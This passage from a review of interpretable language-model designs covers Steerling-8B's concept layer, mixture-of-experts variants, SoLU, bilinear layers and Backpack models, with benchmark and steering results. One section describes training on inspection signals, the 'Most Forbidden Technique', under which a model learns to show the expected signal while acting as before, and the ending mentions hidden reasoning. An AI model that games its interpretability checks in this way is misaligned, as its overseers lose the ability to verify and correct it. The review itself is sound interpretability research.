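| DeepSeek 7B | About 2 | 64.3 | 11.7 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | About 2 | 66.1 | 50.9 | 61.8 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | About 16 | 71.1 | 32.4 | 60.0 |

Steerling beats LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek only because of its mathematics scores. The company added mathematics to the last stage of training after early results were poor. LLaDA, another diffusion model, did better on both groups of tests with about twice the compute. Steerling is capable for the amount of compute used to train it, but this comparison doesn't show how much its concepts hurt its performance, because the models also differ in data and training methods.

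The interpretability part of the claim rests on four measures, all of which improved with compute. Three of them track things the training objective rewards, so they should probably improve with more training: detecting the labelled concepts, keeping known and discovered concepts separate, and leaving little for the residual. The fourth is a language model's rating of how well the words a concept promotes match its label. It is more informative because the small models were not directly trained to improve it. Steerling scored 3.77 out of 5 on this measure. Ismail and colleagues had found that concept detection stayed flat as model size increased, although they used a different measure.

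None of the four measures tests whether a person can predict or correct the model's behaviour. The company did ask people to rate its concept labels, which scored 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for labels written by other people. But the raters saw words typical of the labelled text, so the ratings are evidence about the concept library, not about how the model uses it.

Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* also draws a comparison with random neuron directions from three open models, which promoted words with no clear pattern. Shone and Dunlap used a better tool to read such directions and rarely found unrelated concepts in a single direction, which weakens this contrast.

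### Whether the labels describe causes

A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable without giving the labelled concepts any causal effect on its decisions. It calls this "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the signal that people use to inspect it. The model may then learn to produce the right signal while doing the same things as before.

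The objection is too strong when applied to the last step of the computation, where each concept's direction adds a known amount to the score. It is more convincing when applied to what a concept's label means and whether earlier layers depend on the concept. Guide Labs accepts that a concept labelled "sports" could also carry hidden information about gender. The earlier layers might also determine the output in some other way, with the last layer only attaching plausible topics to it.

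Steering experiments test this more directly. Near the end of the main training run, the company added concepts' own directions to the model's earlier layers, but roughly a third of the concepts never activated at any strength. After the company trained the model specifically to respond to such additions, steering's score rose from 1.020 to 1.148 out of 2 on a test that combines how strongly a concept appears in the text with how well the text reads. This was only about as good as naming the concept in the prompt, which had scored 1.156 before the extra training.

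In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) reported less favourable results from an outside test of Steerling. They used it to detect medical emergencies in patient cases, then tried to correct its mistakes by changing the 20 concepts most associated with each kind of hazard. They also tried post-hoc methods on Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
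|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts suppressed | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to high values from correct detections | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts suppressed | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, hazard latents of an SAE raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, one direction strongly added | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing the hazard concepts did no better than changing random ones. The direction added to Qwen came from comparing its activations on hazards it detected with those on hazards it missed. Adding this direction was the only intervention in the table that corrected more answers than it made wrong. The SAE was a weak point of comparison because the researchers trained it on only 400 cases.

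The test covers only one task, and Steerling's concepts are general topics, though Basu and colleagues describe them as medical. Basu and colleagues also replaced activations in the concept layer, while Guide Labs had trained the model to respond to directions added earlier in the network. Even so, a doctor would expect changing a hazard concept to affect hazard detection more than changing a random concept. The labelled concepts account exactly for the final sum, but evidence that they control the model's behaviour is still weak.

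### Experts that specialise

A mixture-of-experts model already has separate parts, and its router leaves a visible record of which experts handled each token. That record is hard to interpret because an expert's number doesn't indicate what the expert does. Each expert covers many subjects, since there are usually few experts for the range of text they handle, and designers typically train the router to share tokens evenly so that no expert goes unused. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) examines a model with eight experts per layer and reports no obvious division by topic. The choice of expert seemed to depend more on syntax.

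*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) makes the experts far smaller and more numerous, with 262,144 in each layer. Storing that many separately would take too much memory, so each expert combines one of 512 shared first halves with one of 512 shared second halves. The 1,024 stored pieces give 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts. The largest Monet model had 4.1 billion parameters and performed about as well as a dense model of the same size.

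Park and colleagues tested whether the experts had specialised by removing those most associated with a subject, such as biology, and measuring the effect on exam questions. Performance generally fell most in that subject. This is causal evidence, which Steerling's labels mostly lack, but it applies to large groups of experts, and a group can matter for biology even if nobody can explain the individual experts in it.

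MoE-X, from *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025), is designed to keep few neurons active inside the experts. Its designers treat a mixture-of-experts layer as one very wide MLP layer in which the router switches off whole blocks of neurons. If there are eight experts of 1,000 neurons each and the router chooses two for each token, at most 2,000 of the 8,000 neurons can be active. MoE-X reduces this number further by using ReLU, which leaves many neurons at zero, and by sending each token to the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. If 5% of the neurons in the chosen experts are active, an analyst has 100 to examine.

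Yang and colleagues tested the design on chess and on ordinary text. Their MoE-X language model predicted text better than GPT-2, and its neurons scored higher on interpretability than SAE latents. The comparison with GPT-2 favors MoE-X because its experts give it more parameters in total. Both results come from models far smaller than current ones. Tigges and colleagues have since found interpretable neurons in a much larger mixture-of-experts model that was not designed for interpretability.

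### Softmax linear units

A smaller change is to replace the function that each neuron applies to its input. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022). Their function, called SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by its share of a softmax, which favours the largest inputs in the layer:

SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ × e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ)

Suppose a layer has eight neurons. If one has an input of 4 and the rest have 0, that neuron outputs 3.55. If four have an input of 1 and the rest have 0, each of the four outputs only 0.18. A feature that activates one neuron strongly passes through almost intact, while a feature spread over several neurons shrinks sharply. This should make the model less likely to spread features out.

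The researchers compared models of up to 64 layers. People looked at the text that most strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They found a clear theme for about 60% of SoLU neurons, compared with 35% of ordinary ones. Because they saw only strong activations, they could have missed other uses of the same neurons.

Elhage and colleagues worried about this. SoLU alone made the models less capable, so they added a normalization step after it, which restored performance. In the example above, normalization lowers the single strong output from 3.55 to 2.65 and raises the four weak ones from 0.18 to 1. The weak outputs were 19 times smaller than the strong one and are now less than three times smaller, so a feature spread over many neurons can still be passed on. The researchers found evidence that models passed on features this way, and concluded that SoLU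 may make some features easier to read by hiding others more deeply. The retrained InceptionV1 had a larger share of readable neurons, but nobody has shown whether it also hides features in a similar way.

### Bilinear layers

Before most current language models multiply two numbers to get a neuron's activation, they pass one of them through a nonlinear function. A bilinear layer leaves out that function:

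activation = (Wx) × (Vx)

with the multiplication done separately for each neuron. Any output of such a layer is a weighted sum of products of two inputs, and linear algebra can rewrite that sum as a set of squared patterns. For example,

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

The first pattern raises the output when the two inputs have the same sign, and the second lowers it when their signs differ. An analyst can get these patterns from the weights without running the model on any text, which avoids the risk that a description based on ordinary text will fail on unusual text.

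Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) interpreted bilinear MLPs from their weights in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability*. In small image classifiers, a few patterns accounted for most of each decision and often looked like parts of the digit or object. The researchers also used the weights to construct changes to images that fooled the classifier, which is good evidence that they had understood something the model relied on. They found small circuits in a language model too, but needed sparse autoencoders to identify the input and output features.

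Bilinear layers give up little capability. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Noam Shazeer found that they did better than ReLU layers and slightly worse than the best alternatives. Depth is the larger obstacle. One layer multiplies inputs in pairs, two layers in a row can multiply four at a time, and ten can multiply 1,024. The exact analysis works for one layer but soon becomes unmanageable as layers are added, even without attention.

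### Backpack models

*Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that keeps its final calculation simple by adding up fixed word meanings. Every word in the vocabulary has 16 *sense vectors*, which are the same in every context. For each new token, the model gives every sense of every earlier word a weight of zero or more and adds up the weighted vectors. A linear output layer then turns the total into scores. Unlike Steerling, a Backpack has no residual, so each score is the sum of the senses' contributions, of which there are 1,600 for a 100-word text.

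The largest model had 170 million parameters and matched the loss of a GPT-2 with 124 million, so it needed about 37% more. The senses took on different roles during training, such as representing related words or likely next words. Hewitt and colleagues traced part of the model's gender bias about occupations to one sense and reduced the bias by weakening that sense everywhere.

Editing a sense vector in a Backpack has a predictable effect because the model applies no nonlinear steps after adding the vectors. This predictability isn't guaranteed in ordinary models. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a standard language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task when added alone but towards an unrelated task when added together. Steerling's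 output layer is linear, like a Backpack's, but its steering method adds directions to earlier layers, so later nonlinear steps can change their effect.

### Where the complexity goes

An ordinary transformer computes the sense weights in a Backpack model. A reader can see that one sense of "bank" received a large weight, but has to analyse the transformer to find out why. Steerling has the same limitation, because its concept module comes after 32 transformer layers and contains about 4% of the model's parameters. Guide Labs says it does "not claim that the entire model is human-understandable".

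Researchers found that when Anthropic's model named the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first worked out the state. A concept layer at the end of a model might show that "Texas" and "state capitals" contributed to the answer "Austin", but it couldn't show whether the model had used Texas as an intermediate step or had memorised the answer and recognised the topic afterwards.

A readable final layer could make the earlier layers harder to understand if training shifts work to them that the final layer can no longer do. SoLU may have had a similar effect within a single layer by hiding some features. Researchers could test for this by applying the same circuit-finding method to the layers below a concept module and to the matching layers of an ordinary model trained on the same data. If the circuits below the concept module were no smaller than the ordinary model's, the design would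 have added a readable summary of the computation without simplifying it.

A readable final step is enough for some purposes. For example, a user can reduce a Backpack's bias about occupations by editing the sense that carries it, without knowing how the model computes the weight on each sense. But checking a model for hidden reasoning requires understanding the computation before that final step.
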